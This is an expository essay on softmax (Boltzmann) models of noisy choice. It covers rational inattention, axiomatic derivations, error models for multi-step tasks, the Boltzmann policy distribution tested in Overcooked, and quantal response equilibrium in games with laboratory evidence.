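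Diffusion models are a better candidate for the mental process behind choices between two options. Psychologists use them to explain both choices and reaction times. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence until the balance in favour of one option reaches a fixed bound. According to Ortega and Braun, the resulting choice probabilities are identical to those of their own model, and precision is proportional to the time the decision takes, which an experimenter can measure.

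### Rational inattention

Matějka and McKay derive the default policy, which Ortega and Braun take as given. In Matějka and McKay's model, a person has uncertain beliefs about what the options are worth and can decide what to find out before choosing. Learning lowers their payoff by an amount λ (lambda) for each unit by which it reduces their uncertainty, as measured by entropy. If they learn by asking yes-or-no questions that each lower the payoff equally, the total loss is proportional to the expected number of questions. They then take the option that looks best. Economists call this *rational inattention*.

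Such a person never pays for a distinction that makes no difference to the choice. If two different findings would lead to the same action, telling them apart would be a waste. The modeller can therefore leave out the findings and work directly with the probability of each action when the true payoffs are *u*. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy has the form

$$P(a \mid u) = \frac{\bar{p}_a\, e^{u_a/\lambda}}{\sum_b \bar{p}_b\, e^{u_b/\lambda}}$$

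where *p̄*ₐ is the probability of taking action *a* on average, over all the payoffs the person thinks possible. This is Ortega and Braun's formula with a precision of 1/λ and the person's own average behaviour as the default. The averages are part of the solution, because the person also chooses them to make the expected payoff minus the cost of information as high as possible. They are uniform, which gives ordinary softmax, when the options look alike before the person investigates.

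Matějka and McKay illustrate the model with a train of known speed and two buses that may be fast or slow. Suppose instead that there is one bus, which is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), that the train is worth 0.6, and that λ is 0.5. Solving for the average choice probabilities shows that the traveller takes the bus 31% of the time overall, with a rate of just under 50% when it is fast and 12% when it is slow. Ordinary softmax with the same precision of 2 gives 69% when the bus is fast and 23% when it is slow.

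If the train is worth 0.75, the traveller always takes it without investigating the bus, even though the bus is better half the time. Ordinary softmax would give every option, including the bus, some chance of being chosen.

The model also gives a sensible answer in the case of the red and blue buses. A traveller who knows in advance that two buses are equally fast can ignore one of them, so adding the second doesn't draw passengers away from the alternative. More surprisingly, adding an option can make an existing one *more* likely, which no random-utility model allows. (Learning about the new option can be a reason to investigate the old one.)

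Limited attention leads to softmax only in combination with an entropy cost of information. Matějka and McKay write that their results "depend crucially" on the cost function. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any one set of prior beliefs, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any random-utility model with additive errors, including probit. An entropy cost is plausible if learning resembles asking a series of equally costly questions.

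Of the four derivations, this one gives the most detailed account of a mind and has more testable consequences. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets the cost of information vary with the circumstances, so that the same person chooses more precisely when information is clearly organised. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) extends the account by making it costly to tell the options apart as well, which pulls people's choices towards whatever features are most common. The regress objection still applies, perhaps with more force, since the person would have to plan the best investigation before knowing what it will turn up. But here too a simpler process may produce the same choices. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) cites proofs by Hébert and Woodford and by Morris and Strack that,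 for certain information costs, some models of gradual evidence-gathering yield the same choices as rational inattention.

### Axioms

Pitis derives softmax from conditions that a consistent chooser should meet. There are four axioms, two of which have two parts:

- *Expected utility.* When the world settles the outcome by chance, the person ranks fixed plans of action by their expected payoff.
- *Dynamic consistency.* The person prefers one plan for what to do after an action exactly if they expect it to be the better plan once they have taken that action.
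- *Independence, for choices.* How many times likelier one action is than another depends only on the difference between their payoffs.
- *Independence, for values.* The probability of an action depends only on how much the person would lose if someone removed it from the menu.
- *Monotonicity, for choices.* A better action is always strictly more likely.
- *Monotonicity, for values.* Improving an option never makes the menu worth less.

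Pitis proves that, with three or more actions, a person who meets these conditions chooses by softmax with some positive precision. The proof of this part needs only the two conditions on choices. Let ψ(*d*) be how many times likelier an action is than another that pays *d* less. An action that pays 10 is ψ(1) times as likely as one that pays 9, which is in turn ψ(1) times as likely as one that pays 8. So ψ(2) must equal ψ(1) squared, and in general

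$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

Exponentials are the only increasing functions with this property. With two actions there is no third one to compare, so probit also passes the test.

A critic who doubts that people choose by softmax should therefore reject independence for choices. It is a stronger form of Luce's axiom, so the red bus/blue bus example is as much of a problem for it as for Luce's axiom.

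Independence for values has a different problem. Together with the other axioms, it implies that a menu is worth the chooser's expected payoff plus a bonus of *H*/β, where *H* is the entropy of their policy and β is their precision. With payoffs of 10, 9 and 0 and a precision of 1, the softmax chooser earns 9.73 on average, and the bonus is 0.58. The menu is then worth 10.31, more than a certain payoff of 10, which is hard to accept if the chooser takes the 9 by mistake more than a quarter of the time. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose, calls the axiom "a strong assumption", and concedes that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable in itself. Rejecting the axiom removes the argument for the bonus but doesn't change the softmax formula.

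Luce wanted to model human choice, whereas Pitis uses the axioms to say how one should design an artificial agent, so this derivation is about neither a person's mind nor a modeller's ignorance. It implies that people choose by softmax if their choices satisfy independence and monotonicity, and whether they do is an empirical question.

### Whether the derivations are evidence

Several derivations arrive at the softmax formula, and Pitis takes this as evidence of its "structural importance". One can accept this and still object that it isn't evidence about people. A proof shows that softmax follows from certain assumptions, and further proofs don't show that anyone satisfies those assumptions.

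The derivations are also less independent than they look. Maximising entropy for a given average payoff and maximising average payoff for a given effort of departing from a uniform default are two forms of the same problem, as Ortega and Braun acknowledge. Rational inattention adds only the choice of the default. All three use entropy or a close relative of it, and the logarithm in that measure produces the exponential in the result. If the measure is wrong for human effort, both derivations about effort fail. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also points to observable differences between human data and data simulated under standard assumptions of noisy optimality, which suggests that the formula doesn't fit.

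I think the best reply is to stop claiming that the derivations support softmax in general, and to use them to work out when it should hold. They make different predictions about things the formula alone doesn't settle. If precision only summarises how well someone has done in one task, as under maximum entropy, we have no reason to expect the same value in another task. If it reflects the effort of thinking, it should rise when people have more time or clearer information. An experimenter could give people with a strong habit in some task less time to decide. If they fall back on the habit, the result favours a default policy, and if their choices spread out evenly, it favours ordinary softmax. If they make the same errors however much time they have, the effort of thinking is probably not the cause.

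## Errors in decisions made over many steps

A commuter picks a route in the morning, then chooses a turn at each junction along the way. The payoff of each turn depends on the turns that follow. To add errors to the best plan, a modeller has to decide whether the errors affect each turn, the route as a whole, or the driver's habits. Softmax can describe all three kinds of error, but the predictions differ.

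In such tasks, a *state* is the situation the person is in, such as the junction she has reached. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Taking action *a* in state *s* brings a payoff *u*(*s*, *a*), and the person wants the highest total payoff over the trajectory.

### Four places for the noise

*Step-level softmax* applies the rule in every state. The person values each action at the total payoff it would bring if she acted optimally from then on:

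$$Q^*(s,a) = u(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right], \qquad P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, and 𝔼 averages over chance events. She may err at every step, yet she plans as if she will never err again. Cundy and Filan describe this as a common model of human planning. They themselves use a *self-consistent* version, which replaces the maximum with the average payoff of the person's own noisy choices. (Models of quantal response in games with several moves assume similar foresight.)

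*Causal entropy* models also look ahead to later noise, but value it differently. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, causal entropy is the sum of the entropies of the person's choices, each given what she knows when she makes it. The modeller maximises it for a given average payoff, as with ordinary entropy in a single choice. Working backwards from the last step gives

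$$Q(s,a) = u(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

The value *V* of a state is the expected payoff from that state onward plus a bonus for the entropy of the choices still to come. A menu gets the same bonus under Pitis's axioms.

*Trajectory softmax* treats the whole trajectory as one option:

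$$P(\text{trajectory}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_t u(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

A *policy distribution* treats the whole policy as one option. If *J*(π) is the expected total payoff of policy π, then

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

The person draws a policy once and follows it throughout, so if she does something odd in a state, she will probably do it again when she returns there.

The names for these models can mislead readers. Cundy and Filan use "Boltzmann-rational" for step-level softmax, while other papers use it for trajectory softmax.

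### Counting routes

Suppose a driver can turn left, where a single route leads to her destination, or right, where a second junction splits into ten routes to it. All eleven routes are equally good. Under step-level softmax, both turns have the same value, so she turns right half the time. Under trajectory softmax, each route has probability 1/11, so she turns right with probability 10/11.

The causal entropy model also gives 10/11. In any task without chance events it agrees with trajectory softmax, because the value of an action is then its payoff plus the value of the next state. When we multiply the probabilities of all the steps, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

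$$\prod_t e^{\beta (Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t))} = \exp\left(\beta \sum_t u(s_t,a_t) - \beta V(s_0)\right)$$

The last term is the same for every trajectory, which leaves trajectory softmax.

A distribution over policies again gives each turn a 50% chance. If we count only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, ten turn left and ten turn right, because each policy also specifies what the driver would do at junctions she never reaches.

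The models also disagree about how attractive a risk of error is. Let the driver choose between a certain payoff of 10 and a junction where she can take 10, 9 or 0. With a precision of 1, the results are:

| Model | Probability of turning towards the ten routes | Probability of choosing the junction over a certain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level softmax | 50% | 50% |
| Self-consistent softmax | 50% | 43% |
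| Causal entropy | 91% | 58% |
| Trajectory softmax | 91% | 58% |
| Distribution over deterministic policies | 50% | 31% |

A driver who expects to make mistakes at the junction has a reason to avoid it, but only self-consistent softmax and the policy distribution predict that she will tend to avoid it. The entropy bonus makes the junction more attractive than the guaranteed 10, even though the junction can never yield more than 10.

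Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for trajectory softmax by counting routes. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share the first turn. Step-level softmax gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, and it gives the same routes different probabilities for the journey back. It can also make a worse route more likely than the best one. Suppose turning left leads to one route worth 9, and turning right leads to one route worth 10 and nine routes worth 9.9. With a precision of 1, the driver takes the route worth 9 on 27% of trips and the best route on 8%.

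Trajectory softmax avoids this but has the red bus/blue bus problem. If the ten routes differ only in which lane the driver uses to cross a square, they shouldn't draw ten elevenths of the traffic. Counting each route separately is reasonable only if people think of them as separate options.

Taxi drivers may well do so, and Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on them. They collected GPS data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They used some of the trips to estimate how much the drivers disliked various kinds of road and turn, then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. The most likely route under trajectory softmax matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for step-level softmax and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

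The difference in log loss was larger, 6.85 per trip against 7.91, so trajectory softmax made a typical trip about 2.9 times as likely. But Ziebart and colleagues fitted it using a limited set of reasonably good routes. Fewer alternatives leave more probability for each route, which may explain part of the difference.

### When chance plays a part

Trajectory softmax needs a correction if the person doesn't fully control the outcome. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events, an approximation for tasks where chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that this approximation can fail badly in other tasks.

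In an example adapted from theirs, a safe road is worth 1, and a shortcut is worth 3 half the time and −100 otherwise. With a precision of 1, the safe road has a weight of *e* = 2.7, a successful shortcut has a weight of ½*e*³ = 10.0, and an unsuccessful one has almost no weight. The formula therefore predicts that people take the shortcut and succeed 79% of the time, but even someone who always took it would succeed only half the time. In effect, the formula treats a successful shortcut as something people can choose, and only subtracts ln 2 = 0.69 points from its value to account for the odds.

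The causal entropy model gives the shortcut its true average value of −48.5, so it predicts that people almost never take it. It avoids the mistake because it counts only the entropy of the person's choices. Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories favours gambles because that entropy also includes the entropy of chance events.

### Errors that add up

If a person errs independently at 5% of steps, only about 36% (0.95²⁰) of their 20-step plans are free of error. Trajectory softmax can produce the same result. Suppose each step offers two actions, and the wrong one loses a point without affecting anything later. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a precision of 2.9 gives an error rate of about 5% at each step. The flawless plan is the most likely single trajectory, but the model still predicts that people will depart from it almost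 two thirds of the time.

How much errors matter over many steps depends on whether people can recover from them. Suppose a walker has a 5% chance of going wrong at each step of a 20-step walk. If she only has to retrace her wrong steps, the walk takes about 22 steps on average. But suppose the walk follows a cliff edge and is worth 10 if she gets across and 0 if she slips, while a safe detour is worth 9. The edge is then worth 3.6 on average. If she chooses by softmax with a precision of 1, she takes the edge 73% of the time when she ignores her future slips and less than 1% of the time when she allows for them.

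In a long task, a constant error rate per step can imply a very poor result, even if each choice is close to optimal. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent, the assumption critics have attacked most.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose a person walks past an obstacle 20 times and always passes it on the left. If both sides are equally quick, a model with independent choices gives this the same probability as 20 coin tosses all coming up heads, about one in a million. If the left is slower, each pass counts as a new mistake, and with an error rate of 5%, the probability of 20 mistakes in a row is about one in 10²⁶. Because the choices are independent, the model's forecast for the next pass is the same as it was at the start.

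Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) object in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that people are consistent, whether through bias, muscle memory or limited computing power. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter, and trajectory softmax still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan prove that under this model, earlier actions give no information about the next one once we know the current state. Step-level softmax and the causal entropy model have the same limitation if the modeller already knows the payoffs and the precision.

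A default policy can represent such a habit, but the modeller has to know the habit in advance. With a distribution over policies, the modeller can learn it by watching. After each action, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the policies that made that action likely. The forecast averages over the policies:

$$P(a \mid s, \text{history}) = \sum_\pi P(\pi \mid \text{history})\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

For the obstacle with two equally quick sides, the answer is simple. Before they consider payoffs, Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities in each state from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how consistent people are. After *n* passes on the left and none on the right, the forecast for the left is

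$$\frac{n+\alpha}{n+2\alpha}$$

With their value of α = 0.2, this is 86% after one pass and 99% after 20. With α = 1, which represents less consistent people, it is 67% after one pass.

It takes more evidence to infer a habit that loses payoff, because *J* adds up the loss over the whole task. If a commuter loses a point a day for 20 days by always taking the slower route, a precision of 1 makes this policy *e*²⁰, or about 500 million, times less likely than always taking the best route, before any of her choices are observed. The first time she takes the slower route, it could be a slip by someone who usually takes the best one, and the habit becomes the better explanation only if she keeps taking it.

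### How Laidlaw and Dragan built the model

Any realistic game has far too many possible policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network that takes a state and a list of 1,000 random numbers and outputs a probability for each action. Each list corresponds to one policy, and drawing a new list produces a new simulated person.

They trained the network to maximise

$$\beta \times \text{average payoff of the policies} + \text{entropy of the distribution over policies}$$

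Maximising payoff plus entropy over policies gives the policy distribution, just as maximising payoff plus entropy in a single choice gives softmax. The payoff term rewards good play, and the entropy term keeps the simulated people different from each other. This entropy can't be calculated directly, so a second network was trained to distinguish the simulated people from policies drawn at random without regard to payoffs. The entropy is lower when the network can distinguish them better.

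To make the forecasts, they drew 50,000 policies, let each play the game, and trained another network on the records to predict the next action from everything that had happened so far. This requires a simulator of the game and knowledge of the payoffs, but no human data.

### The tests in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model in Overcooked, the cooking game that Yang and colleagues also used. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each step, each cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both see the whole kitchen and share the score for each soup they deliver. They have to divide the fetching, cooking and serving without getting in each other's way.

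Good teams can do the same task in different ways. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) describes pairs of programs trained to work as cooks in a simulated kitchen. One training method produced a pair in which the same cook always delivered the soup, while with another method the cooks learned to circle the kitchen and take turns, which was faster.

The human data came from an earlier study by Carroll and colleagues, who had recorded people playing with each other. Each game lasted about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan used three kitchens and asked each model to predict a player's next action from the game so far. They compared the policy distribution with four alternatives:

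- The random policy.
- Trajectory softmax.
- A near-optimal program that had trained by playing with copies of itself.
- An imitation model trained on recordings of other people.

Trajectory softmax and the near-optimal program predicted no better than the random policy in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as the imitation model, which had learned from far more human data. For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan show a player who makes the same mistake whenever a certain situation comes up. The policy distribution adapts to the mistake during the game, while softmax keeps making the wrong prediction.

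The result is weaker evidence against softmax than it seems, because Laidlaw and Dragan didn't fit the precision to the human players. They set it to 10, the lowest value at which the simulated cooks still scored much above zero. Softmax includes the random policy as a special case, so with the best-fitting precision it can't do worse than random on the same data.

A bigger problem is that people mostly wait in this game, so a model can score well by predicting "stay". Laidlaw and Dragan checked this with a version of the policy distribution that used no information about payoffs and learned only from watching the player. It predicted about as well as the full policy distribution and the imitation model, largely because it kept predicting "stay". When they removed the "stay" actions, this version did poorly. Softmax did better than before, but still worse than the full policy distribution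 and the imitation model. Learning from a player's past therefore helps a lot in predicting when they wait, but predicting their moves also requires knowing what they are trying to achieve.

The policy distribution still assumes that people are probably near-optimal, so it may fail for someone who plays very badly, as Laidlaw and Dragan concede. In these kitchens, people played close enough to optimally for the assumption to help.

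Each model was also used as a training partner for a program that would later cook with a person. Programs trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with softmax, and came close to those trained with an imitation model. Surprisingly, giving the program a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference, even though the policy distribution's main advantage as a predictor was that it learned from those actions.

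The final partner in these tests was an imitation model trained on recordings that the other models had not used. Carroll and colleagues had found that results with such a model correlated well with results with real people. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitation models with recorded human play in three kitchens and found that the models didn't cover its full range. The collaboration results are therefore weaker evidence about people than the prediction results.

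### Later models of consistent people

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* models consistent partners by giving simulated cooks extra payoffs for particular events, such as picking up an onion or a dish. A cook who gains 5 points from picking up onions will keep picking them up even when the team needs something else. This error is optimal behaviour for an unusual payoff, so the cook errs consistently without the model needing a distribution over all policies. The modeller has to choose which events can earn extra payoffs.

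*Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) uses a much shorter list of policies. A program plays a version of Overcooked with a teammate that follows one of four known policies: play optimally, act randomly, play optimally but always receive ingredients near the upper counter, or do the same near the lower counter. The program updates the probability of each policy as it plays until it identifies the right one. This requires far less computation than Laidlaw and Dragan's model, but the teammates were programs that followed one of the four policies exactly, and people may not follow any of them.

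People may also change their habits during a game. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a program that keeps blocking a person's way to the onions until the person decides to use only tomatoes, after which blocking the onions is no longer useful. A model that assumes one fixed policy per game would give too much weight to what the person did before the change, so the paper lets the modelled person's policy change in response to their partner.

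### Precision that varies

A person may also be careful in some states and careless in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the single precision in trajectory softmax with one that depends on the state:

$$P(\text{trajectory}) \propto \exp\left(\sum_t \beta(s_t)\, u(s_t)\right)$$

This formula can describe a cook who is reliable in an open kitchen but clumsy in a narrow passage. Lerner wanted to compare it with ordinary softmax and the policy distribution on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, but he didn't manage to run the experiments. His preliminary results cover only simulated people in a simple grid world, where the method could recover their payoffs and precision.

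Such a test should check for a side effect of the formula. Suppose a driver handles ice badly, so her precision is low on icy roads. Multiplying by a low precision also shrinks the penalty for driving there, so the model makes her *more* likely to choose an icy route, when in reality she would probably avoid it. Using β(*s*) in step-level softmax instead would make her steering less reliable on ice without making the ice more attractive.

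Precision that varies between states is also hard to estimate, since choices reveal only the product of precision and payoff. Lerner acknowledges that he can't separate the two from one person's behaviour. To separate them, he assumes that several people want the same thing and differ only in where they are skilled. This assumption is plausible for players given the same instructions, but much less so for commuters.

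Cundy and Filan let precision depend on practice. In their model, people choose by softmax among single actions and whole sub-plans, such as "take a taxi" or "drive to work". Within a practised sub-plan, they either make no errors or choose with higher precision than when selecting the sub-plan. This fits the view that precision reflects the effort of deciding, because a well-practised skill needs little thought. Cundy and Filan also report that adding sub-plans made it much easier to predict which article players of a Wikipedia navigation game were trying to reach.

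Sub-plans change how errors accumulate. If a person completes a 20-step journey as four practised sub-plans and errs only in choosing them, with a probability of 5% each time, 81% of journeys are free of error, compared with 36% if the person had the same chance of erring at every step. Sub-plans can also explain some repeated mistakes. In one of Cundy and Filan's examples, a taxi driver has to reach a place just west of where she works. She drives to work first and then turns back, because she knows that route well. She could take a direct route, but she would have to choose correctly at every junction to find it.

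## Games in which every player errs

When a taxi driver misses a turn, the fastest route for other drivers stays the same. In a game, one player's mistakes can change another player's best response, which in turn changes how much the first player loses from those mistakes. A modeller who adds errors to a game therefore has to decide what the players know about each other's errors.

### Quantal response equilibrium

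The most common assumption is that they know exactly how often the others err. The economists McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) built it into *quantal response equilibrium*, which they introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Each player chooses noisily, usually by softmax, and values each action at its expected payoff given the noisy choices of the others:

$$P_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a,\,P_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u_i(b,\,P_{-i})}}$$

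Here λ is the precision, and *u*ᵢ(*a*, *P*₋ᵢ) is player *i*'s expected payoff from action *a* when the other players follow the policies *P*₋ᵢ. Each policy depends on the others, so the equations must hold for all players at once. A solution is a *fixed point*, meaning that putting its policies into the right-hand side returns the same policies. At least one exists whenever choice probabilities change continuously with payoffs, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) explain in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

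A lopsided version of matching pennies shows how this works. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities make the other indifferent between their two options. Column plays Left 10% of the time, so Up and Down both give Row an expected payoff of 0.9, and Row plays Up half the time. Row's prize of 9 therefore affects only how often Column plays Left.

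We can find the noisy equilibrium for a precision of 1 by starting from a guess and correcting it. If Column played Left half the time, Up would be worth 4.5 and Down 0.5, so Row would play Up 98% of the time. Column would respond by playing Left 28% of the time, Row would then play Up 85% of the time, and Column would play Left 33% of the time. After a few more corrections, the numbers settle at 89% for Up and 31% for Left. Column mistakenly plays Left often enough to make Up worth 2.8, compared with 0.7 for Down, so Row has a good reason to play Up.

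| Precision | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| Infinite | 50% | 10% |

Higher precision doesn't always bring play closer to the Nash equilibrium. At zero precision, Row plays at random, which in this game happens to match Row's Nash probability. Row then moves away from that probability until precision reaches about 1.2, and returns to it only as Column's mistakes disappear.

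At a precision of 1, Row is further from Nash play than a coin toss would be, but much closer to a best response. Given what the other player does, Row closes 79% of the gap between the random policy's payoff and the best response's, and Column closes 37%. They have the same precision, and Column does worse only because its mistakes lower its payoff less (by 0.8, compared with 2.1 for Row), so it makes them more often. We therefore can't infer a player's precision directly from how close to optimal their play is.

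As precision goes to infinity, a quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey also show that, in almost every game, the softmax version selects exactly one of the Nash equilibria. To find it, one starts from the random policy at zero precision and follows the equilibria continuously as precision rises.

Suppose two friends decide separately whether to go to a concert. Going together is worth 4 to each of them, going alone is worth 0 and staying at home is worth 3. Both going and both staying at home are Nash equilibria. If each goes half the time, going is worth only 2 on average, so both become more likely to stay at home as they become more precise. With a precision of 1, each goes 6% of the time, and this share approaches zero as precision keeps rising, even though both would be better off at the concert together.

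At a precision of 5, the same game has three noisy equilibria: each friend almost never goes, goes 83% of the time, or goes 99% of the time. The equations don't determine which will occur, so a modeller needs some other reason to choose one.

### What people did in the laboratory

The economist Jack Ochs had people play a version of the lopsided game for 52 rounds, with a prize of 4 for Row instead of 9. The Nash equilibrium has Row play Up half the time and Column play Left 20% of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to these data, and Bland and Turocy (2025) repeated the analysis in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*:

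| Rounds | Up, observed | Up, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.5% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.9 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.6 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.3 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | infinite |

(The precisions apply to rescaled payoffs, in which both players' largest prize is worth about 1.1.)

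For most of the experiment, players departed from the Nash equilibrium in the direction the model predicts. Row played Up more than half the time, and Column played Left more than 20% of the time. The model fits almost perfectly in rounds 33 to 48, but its prediction for Row is off by nearly nine percentage points at the start. In the last four rounds, Row played Up less than half the time, which the model can't explain at any level of precision, though so few rounds are weak evidence.

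Row's preference for Up is an example of the *own-payoff effect*: players choose an action more often when their own prize for it rises, although the Nash equilibrium predicts no change. Goeree and colleagues list several other experiments on lopsided matching pennies with the same result.

Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended that quantal response equilibrium replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark, because it almost always explains the direction in which people deviate from Nash equilibrium. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) quote this recommendation in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, but also list cases where the model failed. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber couldn't fit both players in their games with a single precision, and proposed giving each player their own. In another lopsided game, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected the model with independent, identically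 distributed errors and could fit the data only after they added risk aversion.

Even when the noisy equilibrium fits the data better overall than the Nash equilibrium, it can fit one player's choices worse. In the first game of an experiment by Selten and Chmura, the Nash equilibrium has Row play Up 9% of the time and Column play Left 91% of the time. People chose these actions 8% and 69% of the time. In the noisy equilibrium, at the best-fitting precision that Bland and Turocy report, the probabilities are 4% and 67%, which is much closer for Column but slightly further off for Row.

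### Games with several moves

McKelvey and Palfrey extended quantal response equilibrium to games in which players take turns in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). In this version, called *agent quantal response equilibrium*, a player errs separately at each move and expects later errors, including their own, as in self-consistent softmax.

McKelvey and Palfrey had earlier studied the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger of two piles of money. Taking it ends the game and leaves the smaller pile to the other player. Passing doubles both piles. Suppose the piles start at 4 and 1 and the game has four moves. If both players always pass, the first player gets 64 and the second gets 16.

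Perfectly precise players would never get that far. At the last move, the second player would take 32 rather than pass and get 16. The first player expects this and so would take 16 at the third move rather than end up with 8. By the same reasoning, the second player would take at the second move, so the first player takes 4 at the first move.

With noise, the modeller also works backwards. At a precision of 0.2, the second player takes 96% of the time at the last move. Passing at the third move therefore brings the first player 8 most of the time and 64 occasionally, or 10.2 on average. Taking brings 16, so the first player takes 76% of the time. Because the first player passes the other 24% of the time, passing at the second move is worth 10.5 to the second player, against 8 for taking. Passing at the first move is worth 9.9 to the first player, more than twice as much as taking.

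| Precision | Takes at move 1 | At move 2 | At move 3 | At move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 38% | 76% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 85% | 98% | almost always |
| 1 | 85% | 98% | almost always | almost always |

A small chance of a mistake at the end can therefore make it best to pass at the start, even for a player who cares only about their own money. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* reports that the model can account for behaviour in McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede experiment that they had previously explained by altruism. In a later study of centipede games, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey counted in the model's favour its ability to explain why players take more often as a match goes on.

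This shows that altruism isn't needed to explain early passing, but the players may still have been altruistic. One could test for altruism by raising all the payoffs tenfold. If players pass by mistake and their precision stays constant, passing at the last move should almost disappear, whereas someone who passes out of concern for the other player may well keep passing.

The model also predicts that people will play differently if they have to commit to a plan in advance. The first player in the four-move game has three plans: take at the first move, take at the third or never take. With a precision of zero, they would choose each plan equally often and so take at once in 33% of games, compared with 50% when they decide move by move. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) works out how such differences depend on the precision and the payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey found that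 their predictions matched some results of an experiment by Schotter and colleagues, in which people played games that differed only in presentation, in ways that many game theorists hold shouldn't matter.

As precision goes to infinity, the sequential version approaches a *sequential equilibrium*, in which every move is a best response from that point on, given reasonable beliefs about earlier play. In almost every game, this limit again selects a single sequential equilibrium.

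### Whether any behaviour could contradict the theory

Softmax equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as its adjustable precision increases, so it can always fit at least as well as that Nash equilibrium. A better fit is therefore only weak evidence for the model. Haile and colleagues proved that if the modeller can choose the distribution of the errors freely, a quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any single game, as long as players take every action at least occasionally.

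Suppose someone chooses between payoffs of 10 and 9 and takes the 9 in 90% of cases. A modeller can explain this by assuming that the person always perceives the 10 correctly but misreads the 9, overrating it by 2 points in 90% of cases and underrating it by 18 in the other 10%. These errors average zero and reproduce the observed choice rate exactly.

Requiring both errors to follow the same distribution doesn't help if they can be correlated. Suppose both are uniform between −10 and 10, and the error for the 9 is always 2 points higher than the error for the 10, except that values above 10 start again from −10. The person still takes the 9 in 90% of cases. The argument also applies to games because the other players' observed behaviour determines the expected payoff of each action, so the modeller can find suitable errors for each player separately.

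Haile and colleagues concluded that any test of the theory also tests some assumption about the errors, not that the theory is wrong. Almost all applications assume independent Gumbel errors, which give softmax. This assumption rules out a lot in many games but little in others. In one of McKelvey and Palfrey's games, with three actions per player, once precision exceeds a certain level, softmax predicts that Row almost never takes the second action. The remaining probability can be divided between the other two actions in essentially any way that favours the better one, so a single adjustable number has to match only a single observed number.

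Goeree and colleagues responded to an earlier draft of this result. They proposed *regular* quantal response equilibrium, which drops the story about errors and restricts the choice probabilities directly:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising an action's expected payoff, with the others unchanged, makes it more likely.
- An action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

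The last condition is a strict form of the monotone choice rule. In the lopsided game with a prize of 9, these conditions imply that Row plays Up more than half the time and Column plays Left between 10% and 50% of the time. Only 20% of the possible combinations of these two probabilities meet both requirements. Goeree and colleagues get one sixth for a game with slightly different payoffs. The conditions also imply the own-payoff effect, so observing that effect supports the whole class of regular models rather than softmax in particular.

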